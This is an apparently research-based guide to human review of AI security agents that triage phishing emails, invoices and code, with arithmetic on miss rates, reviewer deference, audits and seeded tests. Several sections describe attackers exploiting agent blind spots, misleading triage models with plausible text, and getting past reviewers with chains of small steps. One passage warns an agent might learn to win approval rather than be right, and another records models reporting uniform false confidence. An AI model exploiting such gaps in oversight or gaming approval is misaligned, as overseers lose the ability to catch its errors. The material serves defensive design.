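Bono reports recall, the share of harmful emails caught, which is one minus the miss rate. For the filter arrangement with this agent, he reports 0.70, which matches the calculated 0.704 after rounding. For the control group, he reports 0.79, but the calculation gives 0.82. Rounding can't explain that gap, because the controls caught 82% of one kind of email and 83% of the other, and any average of the two must lie between them. Bono doesn't explain the gap either. He adjusts for experience when he estimates the difference between the groups, because the least experienced analysts had better recall and the group with verdicts had fewer of them, but he doesn't say he adjusted the control group's own average.

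How much protection the filter appears to lose depends on which figures are used. It catches 12 points less than unaided analysts by the calculation, 9 points less by Bono's two averages, and 4 points less after his adjustment. The 4-point difference is not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the agent improves productivity without reducing protection. But the groups are too small to rule out a loss of about 15 points.

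### When the attacker chooses the email

All these results assume an ordinary attack, which the agent misses one time in five. An attacker who knows one of the agent's blind spots can choose an email that the agent always misses, so P(agent wrong) becomes 1 and P(agent right) becomes 0. The first half of the formula is then zero, and the combined miss rate equals the rate at which reviewers miss attacks that the agent has wrongly cleared.

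An attacker may also be unsure whether an email will fall into one of the agent's blind spots. Suppose the chance is 50%, and the agent always misses emails in a blind spot and misses others at its usual rate of 20%. P(agent wrong) is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%.

| | Ordinary attack (agent misses 20%) | Attacker guesses (agent misses 60%) | Known blind spot (agent misses 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
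| Reviewers see the verdict | 18.8% | 32.4% | 46% |
| Reviewers work unaided | 17.8% | 17.4% | 17% |
| Filter arrangement | 29.6% | 64.8% | 100% |

The number of attacks that get past unaided review barely changes across the table, because the attacker has learned about the agent but not the reviewers. The advisory arrangement looked as good as unaided review against ordinary attacks, but it now lets through nearly three times as many.

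Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the covariance formula to pairs of programs that detect network intrusions, and they too recommend measuring misses by type of attack. An example with invented but realistic numbers from Strigini and colleagues shows how the type affects the combined miss rate:

| | Share of cancers | Software misses | Reader misses if software is right | Reader misses if software is wrong | Combined miss rate |
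|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 14.3% |
| Difficult cases | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 60.5% |

The average combined miss rate is 18.9%. Making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cases lowers that average only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cases when the software is wrong as when it is right (t is 0.04). The same improvement on difficult cases, where t is 0.5, lowers the average to 17.1%, even though easy cases are nine times as common. These averages reflect how often each kind of case occurs, but an attacker would send only difficult ones. Against that attacker, improving the software on difficult cases cuts the miss rate from 60.5% to 42.1%, while improving it on easy cases has no effect.

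Improving the agent can also change how reviewers treat it. In the phishing example, halving the agent's miss rate to 10% should reduce the combined miss rate from 18.8% to 15.4%. But if reviewers trusted the better agent so much that they missed 80% of the attacks it wrongly cleared, the combined rate would return to 18.8%, and an attack in a blind spot would succeed 80% of the time instead of 46%. The 80% is hypothetical, but Campagner and colleagues found a similar pattern in clinical case studies. When the AI was much more accurate than the clinicians, people corrected its errors less, which they call a "dominance trap".

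A good enough agent may even seem to do better without reviewers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who ignore how much the AI's information overlaps with their own, and finds that beyond some level of ability the AI alone outperforms the person it assists. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still passed 12% of the harmful emails it had correctly flagged. With the trial's figures, automatically blocking every flagged email would let fewer attacks through than leaving the decision to those analysts, if the agent misses less than about 18% of harmful emails. But automatic blocking would also stop every harmless email the agent flags, and would never stop an attack in the agent's blind spots.

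### Sending more than one email

An attacker can usually try again. If each email has a 46% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.46)² = 71%

With five emails, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%. Unaided reviewers miss 17% of such emails, so against them the chance is 31% with two emails and 61% with five. In a filter arrangement, the first email is enough.

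The attempts are not independent if the same analyst gets both emails and analysts differ in how much they defer. In the extreme case, 46% of analysts accept every clearance and the rest accept none, so a second email to the same analyst adds nothing and the chance stays at 46%. Littlewood derives the general result for machine parts. A part that has failed once is probably weak, so second failures are more common than independence predicts. Near-identical emails have a similar effect, because an analyst who recognizes one as an attack will probably recognize the other.

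A warning also links the attempts. If an analyst who catches the first email alerts colleagues, and they then examine the second as carefully as if the agent had never cleared it, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.17, or 55%. But an attacker who learns from the first failure may send a better second email, which raises the chance. If each email still has an overall 46% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds lies between 46% and 92%, however the attempts are linked. An attacker who learns that the first email worked may send many more. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it.

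Repeated attempts also carry a risk for the attacker when reviewers see the verdicts, but not in a filter arrangement. If the attacker sends two independent emails, these reviewers will catch at least one 79% of the time. In about half of all cases they will catch exactly one, which gives the team a reason to search for the other.

### What the model leaves out

The 46% comes from 56 analysts, so the true rate could plausibly be about 33% to 60%. It was also measured on the trial's artificial misses. The control group found these no harder to catch than the other harmful emails, which kept the covariance near zero. An email that really fools the agent may be easier or harder for a person to catch.

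An attack that gets past the agent might be easier for a person to spot, because whatever hides the harm from the agent looks odd to a person. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies with 470 people in total, who recognised 62% of phishing pages that had got past an automatic detector and 51% of ordinary phishing pages. Some kinds of evasive page were no easier to spot than ordinary ones. The attack might be harder to spot if the email contains few signs of harm for anyone to find.

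To see how this changes the result, we can assume that when the agent wrongly clears attacks, reviewers always miss the same share of those they would have caught alone. In the trial, that share was 35%.

| Reviewers miss when working alone | Reviewers miss after a wrong clearance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 33 points |
| 17% (the trial) | 46% | 29 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
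| 80% | 87% | 7 points |

Deference does the most damage when people can easily recognise the attack. When they can hardly recognise it, hiding the agent's verdict helps little, and reviewers need better evidence or more time. Treating the share as constant is only a rough assumption, since the trial and the radiology studies gave values between 18% and 54%.

The model also treats the reviewers' miss rates as fixed, but these may change once reviewers learn of an attack. If reviewers start to judge cleared emails as carefully as unaided analysts do, the miss rate for a blind-spot attack falls from 46% to 17%. If their deference only halves, the rate falls to about 32%, and it may rise again after some weeks without a known attack. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, which include this kind of trust loss, more frequent attacks were not always more effective.

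Reviewers could also overreact and stop trusting the agent's flags. If their miss rate on flagged attacks then rose from 12% to the control group's 18%, the combined miss rate for ordinary attacks would rise by almost 5 percentage points, unless they also became more careful with cleared emails.

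## Choosing who reviews what

A filter arrangement lets through every attack the agent fails to detect. An advisory arrangement stops some of these attacks, but misses many because reviewers defer to the agent. Some researchers would close cleared items without human review, while others would redesign the review to give human judgement more weight.

### The dispute over cleared items

Bono argues that analysts have better uses for their time than reading emails the agent has cleared. By his calculation, analysts who see only flagged emails find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working without the agent. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, they still find 3.1 times as many. Between 78% and 87% of the gain comes from skipping cleared emails. He adds that reading those emails would protect the company very little, because analysts tend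 to agree with the agent.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the analysts in his trial still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. A better argument is that such attacks are normally rare. In the earlier queue of 1,000 emails, reading the cleared pile would take 16.5 hours and uncover about one of the two missed attacks. If a typical missed email leads only to a password reset, finding one isn't worth two working days.

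Mitchell and colleagues reply, in effect, that reviewers are inattentive because of how organisations use them. Bono's own figures support this, since analysts missed 46% of the wrongly cleared emails when they saw the verdict and 17% when they didn't. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that, over time, people who rarely do a task will lose the skill to do it and become less able to notice when the agent goes wrong. If the vendor also treats every unchallenged verdict as a success when it trains the next version, the agent may become better at getting approval than at being right. These long-term concerns rest on research into automation in general, and nobody has yet followed a team of reviewers for years to see whether the same happens with AI agents.

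Dykstra asks instead whether the organisation can account for what it doesn't know. Somebody should be able to say what the agent checked, what it left unchecked, who accepted the remaining risk, and what would change their mind. A person in the loop adds accountability only if they have the evidence, time and authority to intervene. By this standard, closing cleared emails without human review can be acceptable if a named manager has accepted the risk and reviews it regularly. It may even be better than having an analyst click "agree" 990 times, which leaves records suggesting a check that hardly took place.

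Programmers are having the same argument about code written by agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of this code has become more common. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written changes that public projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written changes. But 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, while 21.5% of human-written changes were examined only by their author. Whether oversight is recovering therefore depends on whether the developer who used the agent counts as a reviewer.

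Bono is right as long as harmful emails arrive in their usual mix and a missed one does limited damage. His argument fails against an attacker who has found a kind of email the filter misses. If ten more such emails arrive, the filter catches none of them, while analysts who read the cleared pile without seeing the verdicts would find about ten of the 12 attacks in it, spending 1.7 hours per attack found. His argument also fails if a single missed email could be ruinous, because the average time needed to find an attack then matters much less. Since a team can't tell from the agent's verdicts whether it is under attack, it needs some independent review even in quiet weeks.

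There are several ways to get it, but the evidence for them is uneven, partly because most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). These experiments are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how a particular team will perform.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The simplest way to stop an agent's verdict from influencing an analyst is to show it only after the analyst has read the email and recorded a judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it prevents anchoring and leaves a record of the analyst's own view.

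Experiments give it mixed support. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier research on one-off decisions, in which making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, for example by committing to an answer first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three similar techniques failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, in a study where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Nobody seems to have published a trial with security analysts. The nearest evidence comes from Bono's control group.

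The order helps only if the first judgement has consequences. An analyst who suspects an email, sees that the agent cleared it and then withdraws the suspicion has still deferred to the agent. One solution is to hold any item that the analyst or the agent suspects until a second person has looked at it.

This can create a lot of work. In Bono's trial, analysts who didn't see the agent's verdicts wrongly suspected 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. At that rate, the cleared pile of 990 emails would produce about 350 false alarms. The trial probably exaggerates the problem, because malicious emails were common in it and the pay rewarded catching them. Analysts in a real queue would raise fewer false alarms, but they might also catch fewer attacks. Reviewers may also dislike the arrangement, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that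 let them rely on the machine. The arrangement therefore suits short queues of important items better than a whole inbox.

Independence also depends on who reviews the work. Mitchell and colleagues advise against using a reviewer who benefits when an item passes. A developer who needs an agent's code to meet a deadline has a reason to accept a clean verdict, whether they see it before or after reading the code themselves.

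### Warning reviewers that the agent makes mistakes

The evidence suggests that warning reviewers about the agent does little to reduce missed attacks, though many teams will try it first because it takes almost no effort. In laboratory experiments, volunteers without medical training searched mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas. A mild warning about the software had no measurable effect. A strong warning, which told people to ignore the marks, reduced some errors caused by misplaced marks but did not significantly reduce misses on images the software had left unmarked. Those images are the closest equivalent of a cleared email.

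Bono also gave his analysts a kind of warning by telling them how often the agent's clearances were wrong, but they still missed nearly half of the wrongly cleared emails. No group saw the verdicts without this warning, so it may have helped somewhat.

Giving people a reason to be careful isn't enough either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could decline to answer. They declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the 1% only to 7%, but it also made them override the advice more often, which improved their accuracy. A security team should therefore reward correct disagreement, but shouldn't expect the reward to make reviewers as cautious as they would be without the agent.

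A warning about a particular blind spot may work better than a general one, because the reviewer knows what to look for. For example, a reviewer who reads "The agent doesn't compare bank details with earlier invoices" can make that comparison in a minute. No one has yet tested this kind of warning on security reviewers in experiments. It also can't help in a filter arrangement, where nobody is there to read it.

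### Auditing a random sample

A team that closes cleared items automatically can still pick some at random and have people judge them without seeing the verdict. Suppose it samples 5% of cleared emails and the reviewers recognise 83% of attacks, as Bono's control group did. The chance that the audit finds a particular attack is

0.05 × 0.83 = 4.15%

If an attacker sends 50 similar emails, the chance of finding at least one is

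1 − (1 − 0.0415)⁵⁰ = 88%

The audit is therefore good at revealing campaigns but nearly useless against an attack that needs to succeed only once. Even in a campaign, an average of 23 emails get through before the audit catches one.

The table shows what larger samples would achieve with the 990 cleared emails from the earlier queue, at a minute each.

| Share sampled | Reviewing time | Finds a single attack | Finds at least one of 10 | Finds at least one of 50 |
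|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 minutes | 4% | 35% | 88% |
| 20% | 3.3 hours | 17% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 8.3 hours | 42% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

These figures depend on the reviewers not knowing the agent's verdict. If they know the agent cleared every email in the sample, they may catch only 54% of the attacks, and the chance of noticing the 50-email campaign falls to 75%. One remedy is to mix in some flagged emails so that reviewers can't infer the verdict. If the attacks are hard for people too and reviewers recognise only 20% of them, the chance of noticing the campaign falls to 39%.

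The calculation also assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of recognising each attack, which may not be true of fifty near-identical emails. In the extreme case, reviewers always recognise 83% of the kinds of attack and never recognise the rest, however often they see them. The chance of noticing the campaign is then 77%.

An audit can do more than find individual attacks. When it finds one, the team can search the cleared emails for similar ones and stop relying on the agent for that type. Reviewers also get regular practice at the task without help, which is one of the exercises Mitchell and colleagues recommend to maintain skills. The audit would take longer than the 50 minutes, though, because at the control group's rate of false suspicion, about 17 of 50 harmless emails would need a second look.

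Audits usually come too late to prevent harm from the items they sample. An employee may have typed a password into a fake page before anyone opens the sampled email. But if the company holds new payments for a day and completes its audit within that day, it can stop any fraudulent payments it finds in the sample.

### Asking a second agent

A second agent costs much less than a person and can read every item the first agent clears, with an item closing only if both clear it. This helps to the extent that the second agent catches what the first one misses, but different models often make the same mistakes.

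Dykstra considers two models with the same instructions, tools and data redundant but not really independent. He would rather test an agent's code change with checks that the agent did not write and can't alter, or have a separately managed reviewer try to prove the agent wrong. For supplier invoices, the first agent might read the invoice while the second sees only the payment records and looks for changed bank details, so a well-written invoice can't mislead the second agent.

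The ALERT-BENCH results support varying the investigation even when the model stays the same. Each additional agent will usually raise more false alarms, though.

The second agent should not see the first one's verdict, because AI models defer too. Liu and Gao compared several ways to protect a model that audits code from a tool's false assurances. Showing an assurance next to the line of code that contradicted it had no effect, because the models did not use the contradiction unless asked to check. In one round of tests, having the model judge the code before it saw the tool's notes raised detection by 5 points. The separate check of each claim, described earlier, raised it by 13 points but doubles the number of model calls. Asking an agent to be sceptical takes less computation, but the gains were unreliable.

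In a filter arrangement, an attacker who can find an item that both agents miss faces no further obstacle. A second agent makes such an item harder to find, but the team should test the two agents together to learn how much harder, since separate miss rates don't show whether the agents tend to miss the same items.

### Withholding the submitter's description

People who submit code usually describe what it does, and people who submit an invoice often explain what it is for. An agent that reads this description may check whether it makes the item plausible, when it should check what the item does. The team can remove the description before the agent reviews the item.

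Liu and Gao cite work on code review which found that withholding unverifiable comments from the model protected it better than telling it to distrust them. In his simulated company, Canale found that plausible explanations in fields the attacker controlled misled triage models more than planted commands did. Both results favour removing such text over warning the agent about it in its instructions.

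However, removing too much information does harm. When Canale withheld the company's own records about people and devices, the share of attacks that reached analysts through one model fell from 30% to 21%. The agent needs those records to tell a routine login from a strange one. A team should remove what the submitter says about the item and keep the information the organisation holds independently.

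Descriptions can also help reveal deception. If a programmer describes a change as a spelling correction but the code alters how passwords work, the mismatch is suspicious. An agent could state what the code does without seeing the description, and a second step could compare the two. This design is sensible but needs testing, and it will flag many honest programmers who write careless descriptions.

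The method hardly works for emails, because the sender's text is most of the item and an agent that can't read it has little left to judge.

### Sending high-risk items to people by rule

The options so far all leave the agent free to clear anything, but a fixed rule takes some decisions away from it. Canale's unrestricted models had discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks they were shown. Canale then built a system with two fixed rules. The first sent analysts every alert that the detection software gave a risk score of at least 0.9, along with certain rare and severe warnings, whatever the language model's verdict. The second let the model close a remaining alert only if it classified the alert as harmless and rated its own confidence at 0.9 or more.

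Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The rules guaranteed that 102 of the 127 (80%) reached an analyst. Whether the other 25 did depended on the model, Google's Gemini 4, which discarded none. The model also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods, generated after Canale had settled the design, it discarded four of the 23 attacks left to it.

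The rules account for only part of the improvement, because Canale had also upgraded the detection software that feeds the model. In one period, Gemini 4 passed 37% of all attacks to analysts with the simpler software and 67% with the better software, with the same number of false alarms. With the rest of the system unchanged, the limits on what the model could close let four more attacks reach analysts in the first three periods and added 2.5 false alarms a day. The model also closed many alerts that belonged to attacks, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. A company where each attack sets off only one alert would have less protection.

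Some of the smaller models that Canale trained reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped them. One of these models discarded 15 of the 25 attacks left to it. A rule shouldn't depend on the agent's own estimate of its reliability.

A rule based on a risk score has a related weakness. The score is high only for attacks that the detection software recognises, so the rule misses an attack that looks harmless to both the software and the agent. A rule based on what is at stake can catch such an attack. For example, a company could send every email about a payment or a change of bank details to a person, however innocent it looks. If this covers 5% of the cleared emails, reviewing those 50 emails without the agent's verdict takes 50 minutes, the same as the random audit. If reviewers miss 17% of attacks, a blind-spot email that asks for a payment succeeds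 17% of the time, compared with about 96% with the random audit and 100% with the filter alone.

The attacker can respond with something the rule doesn't cover, such as an email designed to steal a password or an invoice just below a payment limit. The team therefore still needs the random audit for everything outside the rule, and should look for clusters of items just under any threshold.

Rules that send items to people for review work only as well as the review itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group wrote rules in advance that allowed, required approval for or banned certain kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.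 This group's block rate for the excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action separately, and 14.5 points lower than that of an automated review.

Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later, and people then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered. But where an organisation already knows it would never want an action, banning it is safer than asking someone to approve it. Dykstra adds that accountable people should set such limits in advance, and that the agent should not be able to change them.

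### Stating what the agent did not check

When an agent clears an item, it usually lists the evidence that the item is harmless. It could also list the gaps in its checks, such as a password-protected attachment it couldn't open, a dead link, or a supplier whose earlier invoices it didn't search. Dykstra wants organisations to record these gaps in a register, connect each one to the claim it weakens, and make someone responsible for each gap.

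The gap should also affect the verdict. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents' actions that can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" and "violation". In its cautious setting, the monitor blocks "unknown" actions as well as violations. Similarly, an email agent could leave a case open when it couldn't open the attachment. This is essential in a filter arrangement, since nobody reads the explanations of closed cases.

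No experiment seems to have tested whether listing what the agent did not check helps reviewers catch more attacks. As related evidence, *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. By that reasoning, "I did not open invoice.pdf", with a safe preview of the file beside it, should help more than a general statement that the analysis may be incomplete. If the same disclaimer appears on every email, reviewers will stop reading it.

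The list should come from the agent's tool log, because the agent's own account may leave things out. Even an accurate list covers only evidence the agent never examined, so it won't reveal cases where the agent opened the right file and misunderstood it, which was a common failure in the code-review tests by Yang and colleagues.

### Writing better approval prompts

When an agent's clearance leads to an action, such as a payment, the approval prompt is a last chance to catch the attack. Microsoft recommends several changes to these prompts, based on a year of attacks by its own testers:

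- Split compound actions into parts before asking for approval.
- Build the prompt from the tool calls that the software will carry out, since the agent's description may make an action sound safer than it is.
- Require stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo or affect many people or systems.
- Use fixed conditions to decide when to ask, because testers could influence agents that decided for themselves.
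- Watch how often the agent asks, since a burst of requests may be an attempt to tire people out.

Microsoft has not published an experiment on these changes, but Hossain and colleagues tested similar ones. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

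| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

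Each group had only 20 people, but the evidence that more information helps is fairly good, because unsafe approvals fell at every step and by 31 points overall. The benefit of the final statement is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, since people approved seven of 30 such requests both with and without it.

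The experiment also qualifies Microsoft's advice to split actions. Each part of the auditor example is harmless alone, and Microsoft's testers got past reviewers with sequences of small steps. A prompt should therefore show both the parts and their combined effect.

An approval prompt built from the tool calls should do more than print raw commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of users' files and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A command to run a script may be one short line, but approving it permits everything in the script.

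If the agent has accepted a fraudulent invoice, an approval request that reads "Pay approved invoice 4471" repeats its mistake. Even though the agent noticed nothing wrong, the software can use the payment order and the company's records to write "Pay €18,000 to an account this supplier has never used" instead, which gives the approver a reason to telephone the supplier.

Better prompts take longer to read, and people refuse slightly more of the legitimate requests. The prompts also depend on the software that writes them. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. When it misses one, the reviewer gets a prompt that looks reassuring.

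### Matching the arrangement to the risk

When deciding what an agent may do, software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered an action's scope, its risk and whether they could undo it. These are some of the right factors for a review process too, but the last should be whether the harm can be undone. An analyst can reopen a closed email case in seconds, but that won't recover data an attacker has copied in the meantime.

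Volume limits how much independent judgement a team can exercise. If a queue is too long for people to review and too dangerous to leave to the agent, the team can narrow what the agent may clear, slow the process, or make the harm easier to reverse.

| Harm from one miss | Volume | Can the team undo it? | Suitable arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | Yes | Filter, with a random audit by people who don't see the verdicts | Reported emails to staff without special access |
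| Small | High | No | The same, with a daily limit on the total value the agent can clear | Small customer refunds |
| Small | Low | Either | Advisory, with the evidence next to the verdict | Edits to internal guides |
| Large | High | For a limited time | Filter for routine items; rules that send the highest stakes to people; a second agent with different evidence; a delay long enough for audits | Supplier payments |
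| Large | High | No | People judge every item in the dangerous categories before seeing the verdict, even if the queue slows down | Code changes that control access to customer data |
| Large | Low | Yes | A person judges first, then compares their judgement with the agent's | Access requests for sensitive systems, with full logging and quick removal |
| Large | Low | No | Two people judge independently, and the final approval prompt shows the combined effect of the action | Large transfers to a new account |

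## Testing the process and investigating a miss

The experiments described so far measure a team's miss rates at one moment. A few months later, the vendor may have updated the agent, new analysts may have joined, and attackers may have found a method that nobody thought to test. The team can keep the figures current by running seeded tests, the defused items hidden in the normal queue, all year. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than 20 years.

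### How airports test their screeners

*Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, 2000) describes threat image projection, a method the US aviation regulator hoped would make screeners more diligent. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button. If the threat was fictional, a message reveals this at once, and the screener has to examine the bag's X-ray again without the added image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

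Airports usually do this to 1% to 4% of bags. The tests also keep screeners in practice, because people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter, and real bombs are extremely rare.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners who spot more projected threats also catch more real ones. They compared about 1.2 million projection tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years at one European airport, with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Projection results can therefore show which screeners do better and whether performance is changing,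 but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

One reason may be that screeners learn what a test looks like. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images from their airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse.

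These flaws seem to matter less than one might expect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but those that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Without the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport would have risen from an estimated 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. An attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so tests that are too easy are more misleading than tests that look slightly fake.

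Familiarity with the test images is harder to rule out. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of its test images every year. We can't tell from the data whether the screeners became more skilled or came to know the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

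### Seeded tests in an AI-assisted queue

The airport software adds the threat after the machine has scanned the bag, so it tests only the person. If an agent reads the queue first, the test item has to arrive through the same channel as real items so that the agent judges it too. For reported emails, a colleague who knows about the test reports the test email in the usual way.

Most tests should be of types the agent regularly misses, because the team most needs to know how reviewers respond to a wrong clearance. The rest should be of types the agent usually catches, so that reviewers don't learn that tests always come with a clearance and always concern the same thing, such as changed bank details.

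A defused test item must be harmless but keep the signs of harm. If a team replaces a fake login page with a blank one, an agent that opens the link and approves the email is right, because the page shows no sign of phishing. A better test page looks like the original but discards whatever anyone types into it. A test invoice can name a bank account that the company owns.

The team also needs a safe way to withdraw each test, and should set it up before sending the first one:

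- A register lists every test, with the time by which it must be gone. Neither the agent nor the reviewers can read it.
- Software consults the register just before the step that could do damage, such as releasing a payment or publishing code, and blocks the test item even if everyone has approved it.
- One person on duty knows about the test, and can step in before a reviewer who catches it blocks a genuine supplier or calls the police.
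- If the agent learns from reviewers' corrections, the team excludes the tests from that material. The agent might otherwise learn to recognise the tests and still miss real attacks of the same type.

The software can reveal the test once the reviewer has decided, as at the airport. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet fictional threats may conclude that a suspicious bag is safe when they learn it was not a test, even though it may contain a real threat. An analyst who reports a suspicious email could make the same mistake, so if the email is not a test, the response should read "This is not a test. Treat it as a possible attack."

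#### Reading the results

A team should report results separately for the agent, the reviewers and the whole process. Suppose a team with an advisory arrangement plants 60 tests over three months, half of them from a known blind spot.

| | Known blind spot | Other types |
|---|---|---|
| Tests planted | 30 | 30 |
| Agent cleared | 27 (90%) | 6 (20%) |
| Reviewers accepted the wrong clearance | 12 of 27 (44%) | 3 of 6 |
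| Reviewers passed the item despite a flag | 0 of 3 | 3 of 24 |
| Got through the whole process | 12 (40%) | 6 (20%) |

Overall, 18 of the 60 tests (30%) got through, but that figure mostly reflects the team's choice of tests. The same agent and reviewers would let through about 23% if ten of the tests came from the blind spot and the other 50 did not. The team should compare each column with the same column from the previous quarter.

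In a filter arrangement, the row for wrong clearances stays empty unless the team adds the cleared tests to the random audit.

These figures are a poor measure of individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 tests per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, and nearly twice as many when most screeners do very well. By the standard formula they use, with 20 tests that share would be only about 32%, and the rest would be chance. At the airport's rate of about one test in 35 items, an analyst would have to review about 3,450 emails to encounter 100 tests, which would take 57 hours at a minute per email. Most teams should therefore pool the results and shouldn't use them to reward or punish anyone.

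Airports still run covert tests because projected images test only how people read X-rays and not, for example, how they search a bag by hand. A few times a year, a security team can likewise send a test through every later step, including the telephone call to the supplier. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends a related exercise called "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewers' judgement makes a real difference.

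### Warning signs between tests

Some signs of trouble appear in data that the team already has. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree with nearly 100% of clearances | If nobody ever disagrees, even by mistake, reviewers may not be judging at all | Whether they defer too much, since most clearances are correct |
| Time spent per cleared item falls | If reviewers decide faster than anyone could open the evidence, they aren't checking it | Whether they are careless or have become quicker |
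| One source sends many near-identical items | Someone may be testing what the agent clears, or repeating an attack that worked | Intent, since newsletters and invoices also follow templates. An attacker can also use many sources |
| Someone traces harm back to a cleared item | The process missed at least one attack | How many others it missed, and whether the cause was a blind spot, chance or a compromised agent |

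The first two signs are especially easy to misread. The university analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied would have shown both. They reused most of the AI assistant's output, and its most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of the time per case, but the evidence may simply have been quick to check.

Seeded tests help to show why analysts are taking less time. If they take half as long as last year but catch just as many wrongly cleared tests, they have probably become more efficient. If they catch fewer, they are probably checking less.

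Near-identical items deserve a closer look if they change slightly each time the agent flags one and stop changing once it clears one. A supplier's template can also produce near-identical items, but there is no reason for those to change in response to the agent's verdicts.

The most reliable sign of a miss is harm traced back to an item the agent cleared, but it comes late and depends on someone doing the tracing. An employee whose password is stolen may never connect the theft to an email from three weeks earlier. Staff who handle stolen accounts, disputed payments and faulty software should therefore routinely ask whether an agent cleared anything involved in the incident.

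### Investigating a miss

Suppose a company discovers that it has paid €40,000 to a fraudster. The invoice gave new bank details for a real supplier. An AI agent checked the invoice and cleared it, and an accounts clerk then approved the payment. The company should immediately ask its bank to recall the money, which won't disturb any evidence. The investigation can then proceed in seven steps.

1. Preserve what the agent saw and said. The investigator saves the original invoice file, including any hidden text, along with the agent's model version, instructions, memory, searches, search results, verdict and explanation. A screenshot of what the clerk saw is worth having too. This comes first because the vendor may update the model and the fraudster may take down a web page that the agent consulted. Asking the agent now why it cleared the invoice is no substitute, since it will produce a new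 explanation, which may have little to do with the original verdict.

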